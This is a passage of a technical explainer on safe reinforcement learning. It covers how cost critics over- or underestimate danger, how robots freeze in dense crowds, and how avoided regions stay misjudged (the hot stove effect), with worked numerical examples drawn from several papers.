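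The conservative critic, like most safety critics, estimates danger under the current policy, so when that policy is clumsy it can greatly exaggerate the danger a better policy would face. If a half-trained robot at tile C falls eight times in 20, the critic learns a danger of 0.4 there, and the recursion passes that estimate back to the tiles before C. A careful robot would fall once in 20, so 0.4 is accurate for the current policy but eight times too high as a measure of what the agent could do from C. A critic could instead assume that the agent takes the safest next action, by using the minimum over next actions in the recursion, but the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

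Replaying stored failures keeps a critic from forgetting them, but it can also make the critic overestimate danger. If half of the replayed moves from tile C end in a fall, when the true share is one in 20, the critic learns a danger near 0.5 unless the training corrects for the extra copies. This exaggeration resembles the designer's deliberate margins, except that its size is unplanned.

*Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, describes another mismatch. The failure limit or cost budget applies to an episode from its start, but several methods compare it with the average estimate over all stored states. States just before a hazard raise this average and states after it lower it, so the average can be too high or too low. If half of the robot's stored steps come before the stairwell and half come after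 it, where the danger is zero, the average would be 0.025 instead of 0.05. Zhang, Lin and colleagues instead store each episode's starting state separately and judge the policy from those states.

They also found that whether the critic overestimates or underestimates cost depends on the penalty weight. On a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, they fixed the weight at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and tried using the lower, the higher and the average of two critics' estimates. The estimates were too high in some settings and too low in others, and no single rule corrected them in every setting. A large weight makes the agent seek out actions with low estimated cost, including those whose cost is underestimated. Their method therefore uses several critics and adjusts how many of the highest or lowest predictions it leaves out, based on the gap between the estimates and the costs measured in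 a test run.

| What raises the estimate | Error or choice | What brings it down |
|---|---|---|
| Adding danger where the policy departs from the data | Choice | A smaller α, or data that match the policy |
| Averaging only the worst outcomes | Choice | A different criterion |
| Taking the upper end of several critics | Choice of margin, scaled by lack of data | A smaller *k*, or critics that agree |
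| Judging a state by a clumsy policy | Error, if the question is what the agent could do | A better policy and a retrained critic |
| Replaying failures too often | Error | Weighting the copies correctly |
| Averaging over the wrong states | Error, in either direction | Estimating from starting states |

More experience reduces only some of these exaggerations. An agent that averages its worst outcomes will still overestimate the danger by the same factor after a million crossings.

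### A smaller set of usable policies

Wu and colleagues wanted to correct critics that predicted too little danger. They started with a standard algorithm that reuses old experience and adjusts λ during training. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes to estimate its true danger, and found that the critic's estimates were far too low and the agent broke its limit. Adding the margin of *k* standard deviations improved safety, but they acknowledge that it can hinder the search for reward.

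If the raised estimate is never below the true cost, every policy that meets the cost limit under the estimate also meets it under the true cost. But a policy that meets the limit under the true cost can fail under the estimate, so the agent can use only a subset of the permitted policies, and that subset may not include the best one. In the stairwell room, the subset contains the long route and some mixtures of both routes, but not the policy of always taking the short route.

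Errors in a danger estimate also do more harm than errors in a reward estimate. A reward estimate can be far off and still rank the actions correctly, but the agent compares a danger estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.10, an estimate stuck at 0.101 drives λ up indefinitely, while one stuck at 0.099 drives it to zero. Wu and colleagues add that tuning *k* alone cannot set the margin precisely, because the critics' disagreement is itself unstable.

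They therefore added a second device, the augmented Lagrangian, which puts a squared penalty on the gap between estimated danger and the limit. In practice this replaces λ with an effective weight:

effective weight = max( 0, λ − *b* × (limit − estimated danger) )

where *b* is a fixed positive number. Suppose λ has reached 10, *b* is 100 and the limit is 0.10. When the robot switches to the long route, its estimated danger is zero and the effective weight becomes 10 − 100 × 0.10 = 0 at once. The plain method would have lowered λ by 1 per round and kept the robot on the long route in the meantime. If the robot goes back to the short route at an estimated 0.25, the effective weight jumps to 25.

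The squared penalty does not directly correct a wrong estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that, under a standard condition on the constraint, it does not change the optimal solutions. A robot whose critic is stuck at 0.25 would still take the short route in 40% of crossings and earn 6.8, but without the swings. The penalty helps indirectly. Wu and colleagues show that with a large enough *b*, the updates to the policy and to λ shrink as the policy nears a local optimum. The agent then collects more data around that policy, the critics agree more closely, and the margin of *k* standard deviations shrinks, which lets the agent use more of the permitted policies.

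This works if the critics converge on accurate danger estimates. But they all train on the same records, so a mistake in those records, such as too many copies of each failure, could make them all agree on an exaggerated estimate.

The experiments support the explanation for errors that more data can fix. On the simulated hopping robot, the raised estimate started too high and approached the true cost as the critics' disagreement faded. On a navigation task with rare costs, even the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from such a sparse signal. Without any margin, the agent broke its limit much more often and never settled within it on two of three tasks, while too large a *k* lowered the reward. Moderate values of *b* also worked best. Performance swung widely when *b* was zero, and a very large *b*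 penalized any step beyond the cautious boundary so heavily that the boundary hardly moved.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method for four weeks on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. An automatic bidder, which could update its policy only once a week, had to maximise payments while meeting each advertiser's target return. In the third week, their method brought in payments of 209 on a normalised scale and missed the target for 18% of advertisers. A method that averages the worst outcomes brought in nothing and missed the target for 23%. The two methods differ in more than their caution, and missing a return target is not catastrophic, but the result suggests that a pessimistic estimate does not guarantee better compliance.

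### The case that critics predict too little danger

Gao and colleagues argue that underestimation is the more pressing problem. They say the bias towards actions whose danger the critic underestimates is strongest once the agent has exceeded its cost budget, because the algorithm then updates the policy to minimise the estimated cost. A dangerous region with a high reward looks acceptable, so the agent goes there. They use this to explain why agents keep exceeding their budgets during training even when a safe and rewarding policy exists.

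They measured the bias in constrained policy optimization and a version of the adjustable penalty weight, which both learn from fresh experience. Wu and colleagues found the same bias in an algorithm that reuses old experience, so it is not limited to one way of training. But none of these critics had a deliberate margin, and Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary critic can either overestimate or underestimate danger.

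The remedy of Gao and colleagues is to raise the estimate near places where the agent has already incurred costs. A memory stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them. For each new state, the method finds the ten nearest stored states and calculates an extra cost:

extra cost = √( sum over the ten of 0.001 ÷ (distance² + 0.001) )

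If all ten neighbours are identical to the new state, the extra cost is √10, or about 3.2, before rescaling. It is about 0.95 if all ten are 0.1 away, and 0.1 if they are 1 away. The critic then learns from the real cost plus β times the extra cost.

The factor β limits the pessimism. After each update, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the cost observed on sampled episodes. It raises β if the estimate was too low and lowers β if the estimate was too high. It also multiplies β by a power of the discount factor that shrinks with every update, so the extra cost eventually fades out.

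Gao and colleagues prove a bound on the harm that a policy update can cause:

cost of the new policy ≤ budget − *I* + a term for the size of the update

where *I* is the total extra cost that the new policy is expected to accumulate. This has the same form as the bound for the conservative critic, with *I* in place of Δ/(1 − γ). If a policy accumulates an extra cost of 5 under a budget of 25, it has to behave as though the budget were 20. What differs is where the charge falls. The memory adds a substantial cost only near recorded trouble, and a policy that stays away from those places keeps almost its full budget.

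The cost estimates provably converge to the true optimal values if every action is tried in every state infinitely often. This assumption is routine in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to keep repeating harmful actions, such as those that make it fall down stairs.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks and four simulated walking or running robots with speed limits. They ran each method six times, for ten million steps per run, with a cost budget of 25. Their method exceeded the budget less often than the comparison algorithms, with similar or higher return. On the speed-limited tasks, it was as safe as two methods designed for zero violations and had a higher return. Its estimates were closer to the true costs.

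Gao and colleagues made two further comparisons that bear on how much pessimism helps. In one, they took the higher of two critics' estimates, a simple version of Wu and colleagues' approach. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to errors that the two networks share. In the other, they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The return fell, and the agent broke its budget more often with a constant of 5 than with 3.

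Gao and colleagues argue that overestimating cost helps in high-cost regions, because it keeps the agent out, but discourages useful exploration elsewhere. Their result with constants limits this case for pessimism, since a uniform increase affects both kinds of region and did not make the agent reliably safe in their test. The memory can also add extra cost in the wrong places, because it estimates danger by distance from past trouble. The robot's short route runs beside the stairwell, close to every fall in the memory, though it is well within the failure limit. Whether the robot ends up too cautious there depends on how quickly β corrects the estimate, and only episodes in which the robot goes near the stairs can update β.

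## Freezing when no action looks safe enough

If a critic exaggerates the danger of one route, the robot can take another. It freezes when the danger estimates for all its moves exceed the threshold, because the filter then blocks every move. The perfect filter that Oh and colleagues study always leaves an agent in a safe state at least one move, because every state in its safe set has a move that keeps the agent inside the set. A learned critic with a numerical threshold does not guarantee this, so the designer has to decide what the agent does when the filter blocks every move.

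### A filter that can block everything

The filter that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use with their conservative critic handles each move in three steps:

1. The policy proposes a move and the critic estimates its danger.
2. If the estimate is at or below the threshold ε, the agent makes the move. Otherwise the policy proposes another, up to 100 times.
3. If none of the 100 passes, the agent makes the one with the lowest estimate.

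Their pseudocode contains only the first two steps and sets no limit on the number of proposals. The limit of 100 and the fallback come from their description of what they did in practice. The agent draws 100 moves and takes the least dangerous one that passes the threshold, or the least dangerous of all 100 if none pass. Taken literally, this rule makes the threshold irrelevant, because the least dangerous move that passes is also the least dangerous of the 100.

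If the agent makes the first move that passes, the threshold does matter, and it changes with the failure rate in the last epoch, which is one round of data collection. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 3% and 100 episodes per epoch, the formula given earlier, ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate), gives:

| Failures in the last 100 episodes | Threshold ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0 |
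| 5 | −0.0002 |

A probability cannot be negative, so after an epoch with more than three failures no move can pass unless the critic outputs a negative number. Even an agent whose true failure rate is 2%, well within the limit, has more than three failures by chance in about 14% of epochs. The algorithm also sets the initial failure rate equal to the limit, so the threshold is zero throughout the first epoch.

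Even the highest of these thresholds is far stricter than the limit requires, as the threshold was for the robot's short route. If a policy fails in exactly 3% of episodes, an accurate critic with no discounting rates the policy's first moves at 0.03 on average, which is 100 times the highest threshold.

The formula makes more sense in the proof, where the threshold applies only to an action's extra danger, which can be negative. After too many failures, a negative threshold reasonably requires the next moves to be safer than the old policy's average. But the filter compares the threshold with the whole estimate, including the danger that all available moves share. If every move from a tile has an estimate between 0.04 and 0.05, a negative threshold makes the filter block them all, even those that are safer than average.

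### Why the least dangerous move ignores the task

Suppose the robot is on tile B and the critic's danger estimates are 0.041 for going on towards the door, 0.0405 for turning back and 0.040 for standing still. All three exceed the threshold, so the fallback picks the lowest and the robot stands still. It has given up a return of 8 to avoid one extra fall in 1,000. A danger penalty with a weight of 20 would subtract 0.02 points for that difference, and the robot would go on. Under the fallback, the smallest difference in estimated danger outweighs any reward.

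The task has some influence, because the agent can only choose from 100 candidate moves drawn from the policy. But 100 draws often include rare moves. If the policy proposes standing still only 2% of the time, at least one of the 100 draws will be to stand still in 87% of cases. An agent whose policy almost always proposes crossing therefore stands still most of the time.

The robot may also dither, turning back at one step and going on at the next. When the estimates are this close, small errors in the critic determine which is lowest, and these errors can change with even a slight move.

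An epoch of standing still produces no falls, so the threshold rises to 0.0003 for the next epoch. The higher threshold helps only if the critic rates some useful move below 0.0003, and the robot has gathered no new evidence about the moves it did not make. A better fallback would choose the most rewarding move among those whose estimated danger is within a small tolerance of the lowest. On tile B, a tolerance of 0.001 would get the robot moving.

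### Robots in crowds

Even a robot without a learned critic can freeze. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described the "freezing robot problem" in robots that move among pedestrians and estimate danger by forecasting where people will walk. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, adds that a feasible path usually exists, so this is timidity in the sense defined earlier.

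One explanation for freezing is that forecasts quickly become vague. Suppose a pedestrian's sideways speed typically differs from the forecast by 0.3 metres per second. After five seconds, the position is uncertain by about 1.5 metres, and a zone that contains the pedestrian 95% of the time is 6 metres wide. A few such zones fill a hallway. If this explanation is right, better forecasts would prevent freezing, and several research groups had worked on improving them.

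Trautman and Krause argued that this would not be enough. A planner of this kind chooses the path with the lowest expected cost, which is the path's length plus penalties for colliding with people:

expected cost(path) = average over forecast futures of [ length + collision penalties ]

If the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk, the average would cover only one future. Each additional person would still occupy part of a fixed floor area, so the penalty for the best path could only stay the same or rise. Uncertainty cannot lower this penalty on average, because a planner that has to act before it knows the future cannot do better on average than one that already knows it. Trautman and Patel express this as a lower bound in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*. If the bound is already too high, as it can be when people walk shoulder to shoulder,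 the robot freezes or goes all the way round them.

The argument depends on defining "perfect prediction" as knowing each person's path as though the robot's movements had no effect on it. But people do react. In recordings of pedestrians, a group walking side by side opens a gap once its members see someone coming the other way. A robot that knew how people would respond to each of its possible paths would find the gap, so the mistake is to assume that people won't react to the robot.

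A planner could simply assume that everyone gives way. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His method treats the robot as one more pedestrian and forecasts everyone's movements together. It starts with separate forecasts, then multiplies the probability of each joint future by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

factor = 1 − α · exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*h*²)

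Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* is about the closest distance at which pedestrians pass each other, and α is between 0.90 and 0.99. When α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two walkers would be in the same place, 0.40 if they would be *h* apart, and 0.99 if they would be three times *h* apart. Futures with collisions become very unlikely, and those in which both walkers shift a little become relatively more likely. The robot then follows the path it takes in the most probable joint future.

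### Objections to the argument

Trautman and Krause overstate their case when they claim that individual prediction and its uncertainty have "little to do with" freezing. Their argument shows that better forecasts are not enough in a dense crowd, but Trautman acknowledges that precise forecasts work well when the crowd is sparse and fail only above some density.

Another worry is that a person may not cooperate, perhaps because they have not seen the robot. Trautman replies that observations take precedence over the assumption of cooperation. If someone keeps walking straight as the robot approaches, the robot updates its forecast and goes around them. This works only if the robot still has the time and space to change course.

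Forecasting everyone's paths together may also fail. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes a robot and a pedestrian reaching a door from opposite sides, with room for both to pass. A planner that leaves out the robot's effect on the pedestrian dodges out of the way. A planner that forecasts both paths together, but keeps the pedestrian's willingness to deviate fixed at its open-space level, predicts that the pedestrian will dart through the gap and plans an equally aggressive move for the robot. Only a planner that lets this willingness change during the encounter sends both through side by side. This is a single simulated encounter, which Sun and colleagues call anecdotal, so it shows that a joint forecast can go wrong but not how often.

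### How crowded is too crowded

Trautman tested his planner in a study of 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during the lunchtime rush. A run was safe if the robot got through the crowd without a collision. Trautman and Patel report that a planner that treated people as indifferent to the robot was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, while the cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108.

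The difference is partly due to when the runs took place, because the cooperative planner made more of its runs in thin crowds. Its failure rates at each density imply that about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of densities as the other planner. That is half the other planner's rate, whereas the observed rate was less than a third of it. At the highest densities, the comparison is based on two or three runs.

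These figures measure collisions rather than stops, but they show that an overcautious planner can still be unsafe. In one run, the robot did not predict that people would make room, so it swung wide to avoid them and hit a wall.

The clearest evidence about stopping comes from a simpler planner in the same study, which could only drive forward and discarded every speed at which the estimated probability of a collision was too high. Trautman found it inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre, or about one person for every 1.8 square metres. Six human operators also drove the robot, for 85 runs in all, and Trautman and Patel report that they did better than the autonomous planner at every density. Their performance gives a rough idea of what a permitted policy could achieve. The operators found densities above 0.4 people per square metre challenging and those above 0.8 extremely difficult,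 and all the planners consistently failed above 0.8. Stopping in a crowd that dense may therefore not be a sign of excessive caution.

A robot's performance suffers well before it stops. Sun and colleagues cite a threefold drop in performance as crowd density rises from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. They argue that the usual picture of a robot stuck in a packed room is therefore incomplete, because a robot that creeps along or gives way unnecessarily makes the same misjudgement. A designer who counts only complete stops would miss most of this loss.

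### Remedies and what they cost

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) avoids freezing in advance, without relying on people to cooperate. It predicts where the people moving into the robot's way will be a moment later, draws the smallest convex shape that contains those positions, and steers the robot around it. A robot counted as frozen if it was stuck or oscillating for more than ten seconds. In simulations where a single pedestrian walked towards the robot from 3 metres away and stopped in front of it, three other planners froze every time and Frozone never did. When the pedestrian started 4 metres away, the other planners froze in 81% to 100% of attempts.

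The crowded scenes were harder. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% to 40% for the other methods. It matched or beat them in three of the four crowded scenes. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues reported freezing rates only for scenes with one pedestrian, and they accept that none of their methods can eliminate freezing without human cooperation. When the crowd is denser than one person per square metre, their system switches to a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

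Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, used such a trained planner throughout. They compared it with a conventional planner in three simulated settings and tracked whether the robot lost its place on the map, which can happen when the crowd hides the landmarks it steers by. Their third system also learned to move to spots with good landmarks.

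| Corridor / supermarket / airport | Frozen | Lost | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 65 / 82 / 84% | 32 / 18 / 16% | 3 / 0 / 0% |
| Trained planner | 17 / 10 / 5% | 63 / 86 / 71% | 20 / 4 / 24% |
| Trained planner that also recovers its position | 3 / 12 / 28% | 36 / 20 / 10% | 61 / 68 / 62% |

In the supermarket, the trained planner cut freezing from 82% to 10%, but the robot reached its goal only 4% of the time because it got lost once it moved freely. In the airport, the system that recovered its position froze more often than the trained planner alone but succeeded far more often. A low freezing rate is therefore a poor measure of success, and freezing may hide another weakness, such as a tendency to get lost.

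A robot can also signal people to move. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) trained a simulated robot that could beep at pedestrians within a metre, and penalised it for beeping too freely. The robot and up to 20 people started on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and had to cross to the other side. With 20 people, a similar robot without the beeper ran out of time in 11.6% of 500 trials and collided in 18.4%. The beeping robot never ran out of time and collided in 9.4%.

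The beeper increased collisions with 10 or 15 people and slightly reduced them with five. With 15 people, it cut the share of trials that ran out of time from 15.8% to 0.2%, but collisions rose from 6.4% to 11.8%. If the designer allowed collisions in up to 10% of trials, only the silent robot would meet the limit, so the beeping robot's higher success rate would not prove that the silent one was too cautious. The simulated pedestrians also moved away whenever the robot beeped at them. This is close to assuming that people will give way, which Trautman considers dangerous.

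### Whether standing still is safe

Fallbacks that stop the agent are based on the assumption that stopping is harmless. This is true for the robot beside the stairwell, since the stairs do not move and a robot that stands still does not fall. It is less certain in a crowd, where Sathyamoorthy and colleagues note that a robot that halts or oscillates may still end up in a collision.

Freezing is a harder problem in traffic, where stopping is also dangerous. Suppose a self-driving car on a busy road encounters an object it cannot identify. The critic correctly estimates the danger of driving past at 0.001, but the filter blocks the move because the threshold is 0.0003. The car stops in its lane, where the chance that another vehicle hits it from behind is 0.0005 per minute. After two minutes, the stop has been as dangerous as driving past would have been, and after ten minutes, five times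 as dangerous.

The filter would not detect this. If the car chooses a move ten times a second and the critic discounts danger by a factor of 0.99 per step, the critic in effect counts only the next 100 steps, or ten seconds. Its estimate for standing still is therefore about 0.00008, well below the threshold. The danger of driving past lies within the next few seconds, so discounting hardly reduces it. The filter repeats the same comparison every tenth of a second and the car stays where it is, although the danger of waiting keeps adding up.

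The training data may make the estimate worse. If the simulator ends an episode when the car stops, or never includes traffic from behind, the critic learns that stopping carries no danger. A catastrophe signal that covers only the car's own collisions also leaves out the danger to a driver who swerves into the oncoming lane to get around the stopped car.

To judge a stop fairly, the critic has to estimate its danger over the whole time it is likely to last and include the harm to others. In this example, the car should wait if the expected wait is less than two minutes. For a longer wait, it should drive past if its failure limit allows a danger of 0.001, and otherwise look for somewhere to stop outside the lane. A filter that checks single moves against a fixed threshold cannot make this comparison because it never adds up the danger of waiting.

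## Avoided regions that experience never corrects

A robot that freezes learns nothing about the moves its filter blocks, and one that avoids a region learns nothing about that region. Experience therefore corrects underestimates of danger but not overestimates. If the critic underestimates the danger of the short route past the stairwell, the robot takes that route and falls more often than predicted, which raises the estimate. If the critic overestimates the danger, the robot goes along the wall instead. Those trips add evidence only about the wall, so the estimate for the stairwell route stays too high.

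### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from a story about a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and never jumps on any stove again, hot or cold (retold in Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*).

Denrell and March show that learning alone can produce risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture. A learner that repeats what went well and drops what went badly becomes biased against options that look worse at first than they are. This bias affects risky options because they are more likely to begin with a bad result, and new options because the learner has few results to go on.

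The bias weakens when the learner adapts slowly or imprecisely, or recalls its experience unreliably. A robot that changes its estimate only a little after each fall, or that forgets old falls, will go back to the stairwell sooner. But Denrell and March add that such a learner also persists longer with options that really are bad.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a low estimate leads an agent to try an option less often rather than drop it. The same paper shows that most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, also end up underestimating an option's value. Denrell and Le Mens (2023) explain in *The Hot Stove Effect* why even a rational algorithm can have the bias. An agent that stays away may therefore have reasoned correctly from what it saw, since another test has drawbacks and might only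 confirm the danger.

The evidence from people is mixed. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page that summarises the research, cites a 2016 finding by Dittmar and Duchin that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the theory, although such executives may also have learned something true about debt. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) notes that the simplest version of the effect, with a single uncertain option, has proved surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. An agent with a hard threshold must show the effect, however, because it gets no new data from the options it rejects as too dangerous.

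### One early fall

Suppose the robot estimates the danger of the short route by counting:

estimate = falls on the short route ÷ crossings by the short route

The true danger is 0.05 and the limit is 0.10. The robot uses the short route until the estimate exceeds the limit, and then goes round by the wall for good. One fall in the first nine crossings is enough, because it puts the estimate at 1/9 or higher. (After a fall on the tenth, the estimate is exactly 0.10, which the limit allows.) The probability of at least one fall in nine crossings is

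1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

A robot that makes its first nine crossings without a fall can still abandon the route later, after two falls in its first 19 crossings or three in its first 29. Over an unlimited number of crossings, the chance that the robot ever abandons the route is 9/19, or about 47%. A robot that does so loses 2 points on every later trip. If it had kept using the route, its estimate of the chance of falling would almost certainly have settled near 0.05.

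Each robot records its falls accurately, but the robots' estimates are too high on average. If many robots each have nine chances to cross, their average final estimate is 0.127, more than twice the true danger. This happens because unlucky robots stop crossing and keep the estimate they had at that point, while the others go on collecting data.

If the true danger is 0.25, the robot always abandons the route eventually, after 1.1 falls on average, and in about 92% of cases it does so within nine crossings. The counting rule therefore always rejects a dangerous route, but it also rejects a permitted one about half the time.

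One remedy is a prior, an initial belief that the agent holds before it has any data. The robot could start its count as though it had already seen one fall in 20 crossings. A single real fall then brings the estimate to at most 2/21, or 0.095, so the robot needs at least two falls to abandon the route. Another remedy is to require 30 crossings before the robot may judge the route. Both make the robot slower to abandon a route that really is dangerous.

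| Rule | Chance of ever abandoning the permitted route (danger 0.05) | Average falls before abandoning the dangerous route (danger 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Count alone | 47% | 1.1 |
| Prior of one fall in 20 | 15% | 2.4 |
| At least 30 crossings first | 17% | 7.6 |
| Prior of ten falls in 200 | Almost zero | 17 |

The mild prior does about as well as the 30 compulsory crossings on the permitted route and leads to a third as many falls on the dangerous one. It causes fewer falls because it still lets the robot stop early when it falls often. But it works so well on the permitted route because it happens to match the true danger. The strong prior almost eliminates mistaken avoidance, but with it the robot falls 17 times on a route that it should have left after one or two falls.

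The designer could also have the robot retest the route occasionally. A robot that fell on its first crossing has an estimate of 1 and needs nine crossings without a fall to lower it to 0.10, which takes 900 trips if it retests the route once every 100 trips. The nine retests would cause 0.45 falls on average if the danger is 0.05 and 2.25 if it is 0.25, and the robot cannot tell beforehand which is the case.

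Whether the avoidance is permanent also depends on how the estimate restrains the robot. A filter with a threshold of 0.10 blocks the route completely. A fixed penalty with a weight of 20 has the same effect here, because 8 − 20 × estimate falls below the long route's 6 as soon as the estimate exceeds 0.10. With an adjustable penalty weight, the failure limit applies to the average over many crossings, so the robot mixes the two routes and keeps testing the short one. At an estimate of 1, it would still take the short route on about 10% of trips, and the nine retests would take 90 trips instead of 900.

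### How one fall closes similar places

A table of counts keeps a separate record for each route, but a neural critic uses the same weights for every state, so a fall in one place changes its estimates for other places.

A simple critic might estimate danger by adding two weights, one for being at an edge and one for the absence of a railing. When the robot falls from an edge without a railing, the training step moves each weight by a quarter of the error, from 0 to 0.25. The estimate is now 0.50 for an edge without a railing and 0.25 for an edge with one, although the robot never fell there. A filter that blocks anything above 0.10 keeps the robot away from both. Four safe visits to the edge with a railing would lower its estimate to 0.08, but the filter prevents them. Safe trips by the wall don't lower it either, because they involve neither feature.

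Rich and Gureckis found the same kind of error in people. They asked 101 participants to collect honey from hives of cartoon bees, which varied in four features, such as striped or spotted bodies. Only bees with a particular combination of two features, a quarter of the varieties, were dangerous. Participants earned 2 cents for harvesting from friendly bees and lost 10 cents if they were stung. One group learned what each hive contained even when they avoided it, while the other found out only by harvesting.

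In a later test without feedback, the group that had always seen the outcome chose correctly 81.5% of the time, while the group that had learned only from its own harvests did so 71.5% of the time. Participants in the second group more often followed a rule based on one feature, so they avoided friendly bees that shared that feature with dangerous ones. On average, they estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% in the other group, although that difference was only marginally significant. Each variety of bee always gave the same result, so bad luck with a friendly hive cannot explain the error.

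In their computer simulations, a control learner that received the same amount of feedback, but on randomly chosen hives, developed no lasting bias. The bias therefore depends on which outcomes the learner sees as well as how many.

Most agents of this kind also train repeatedly on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Each replay of the fall from the unprotected edge halves the remaining error, so the estimate for that edge rises towards 1 and the estimate for the edge with a railing rises towards 0.5. The robot would now need six safe visits to clear the edge with the railing instead of four, even though it has not been near an edge in the meantime. If the buffer also held safe visits to the railing, training would gradually and correctly attribute all the danger to the missing railing.

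If the buffer holds a million steps and each crossing takes 100, a fall stays in the buffer for 10,000 crossings. Once the fall drops out, the critic may forget it and the robot may try the edge again, which is the unreliable recall that Denrell and March describe. Some methods store failures in a separate memory to stop the critic from forgetting them, but this also removes the robot's chance to return to the edge through forgetting.

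Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) describe two related problems in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. In their driving simulator, a car that left the road could stay there until the episode ended, which filled the buffer with uninformative unsafe steps early in training and severely hindered learning. They solved this by ending the episode at the first unsafe event. They also say, without giving figures, that too many updates per step quickly make a policy over-conservative when costs are rare and either 0 or 1. They therefore used one update per step, down from the 20 that Wu and colleagues had used with denser cost signals.

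### A maze with a risky path and a safe one

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows an agent that gives up on a route it has not explored properly. The agent crosses a simulated maze to a goal. The short path runs through a cell where a guard may be waiting, and the agent cannot see the guard in advance. Crossing this cell costs 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard. The long path always costs 4. The agent loses 1 point for each of its first 32 steps and earns 16 points at the goal.

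The cost budget is 5, and it applies to the average over the worst 5% of episodes. If the guard is there in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which would be within the budget. But the worst 5% of episodes all involve the guard, so their average is 20. The long path is therefore the right choice. Going nowhere is the worst option, because an agent that never arrives loses 32 points, while any route to the goal loses at most 16. (McCarthy and colleagues also put a bonus of 1 point in one corner, to draw agents towards the long path.)

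They trained each agent ten times for 500,000 steps. An agent that limits only its average cost took the short path every time. A standard risk-averse agent often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to conservative exploration, caused by an overestimate of what the long path costs. Their own method fared better:

| Guard present in | Standard risk-averse agent finds the long path | Optimistic agent finds the long path |
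|---|---|---|
| 15% of episodes | 60% of runs | 100% of runs |
| 10% of episodes | 30% of runs | 80% of runs |

The optimistic agent also needed fewer steps on average, 230,000 against 308,000 when the guard was more common and 263,000 against 425,000 when it was rarer. These averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps.

Their method, ORAC, trains several cost critics and uses their disagreement in the opposite way to the cautious methods described earlier:

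optimistic cost = mean of the critics − β × their standard deviation

Recall the unfamiliar route that four critics rated at 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.15. Adding two standard deviations gave an estimate of 0.17 and closed the route. Subtracting two gives −0.07, so the route looks harmless and the robot goes to see. ORAC makes the expected reward optimistic too, by adding the disagreement between two reward critics. At each step during training, it starts from the action the policy prefers and shifts it a limited distance in the direction that improves

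optimistic reward − weight × optimistic cost

The weight is the usual penalty weight λ, which falls when the optimistic cost is under the budget and rises when it is over. The policy still trains on the ordinary, risk-averse estimates. The optimism affects only which experience the agent collects, and it fades during training.

In the maze, the standard agent abandoned a goal that it could have reached within its budget. The cause is less clear. McCarthy and colleagues do not report the critics' predictions for the long path, so the overestimate is a plausible inference rather than a measurement. Optimism about reward may also account for part of the improvement, since the experiment changed both kinds of optimism at once. When they calculated the worst-case average differently, the standard agent never found the solution, which they attribute to a harder optimisation problem. Some of the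 failures could therefore reflect an inability to find the solution rather than excessive caution.

Outside the maze, the gains were smaller. In a navigation task with moving obstacles and a cost budget of 10 for the worst half of episodes, ORAC's cost was 9.6 and the standard agent's was 11.9, at almost the same reward. When the budget applied to the worst quarter, ORAC earned more reward (11.2 against 10.1), but both agents exceeded the budget, and the difference in reward was well within the spread between runs. In a building simulation with random power cuts, ORAC's reward was about 8% better, and both agents stayed within budget.

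Greater optimism about cost may not make the final policy less safe. On the task with moving obstacles, McCarthy and colleagues varied β, which controls this optimism. The lowest value, 0.5, led to the highest final cost, at 14.3, compared with 9.6 for β = 1 and 10.3 for β = 1.5. They suggest that optimistic agents collect more experience where they are uncertain and so learn to avoid costs better. The evidence is thin, since two of the three settings had only four runs each. These figures also describe only the finished policy, and McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration.

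### Exploring up to a cost limit

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to keep optimistic exploration within the cost budget. When the estimated cost is over the limit, COX-Q explores only in directions that are expected to reduce cost without reducing reward. It also caps how far each action may shift. For example, if the preferred action has an estimated danger of 0.06, the limit is 0.10, and each unit of shift raises the estimate by 0.02, the shift can be at most 2 units. In most of their tasks, COX-Q also lowers this cap when recent costs have exceeded the budget.

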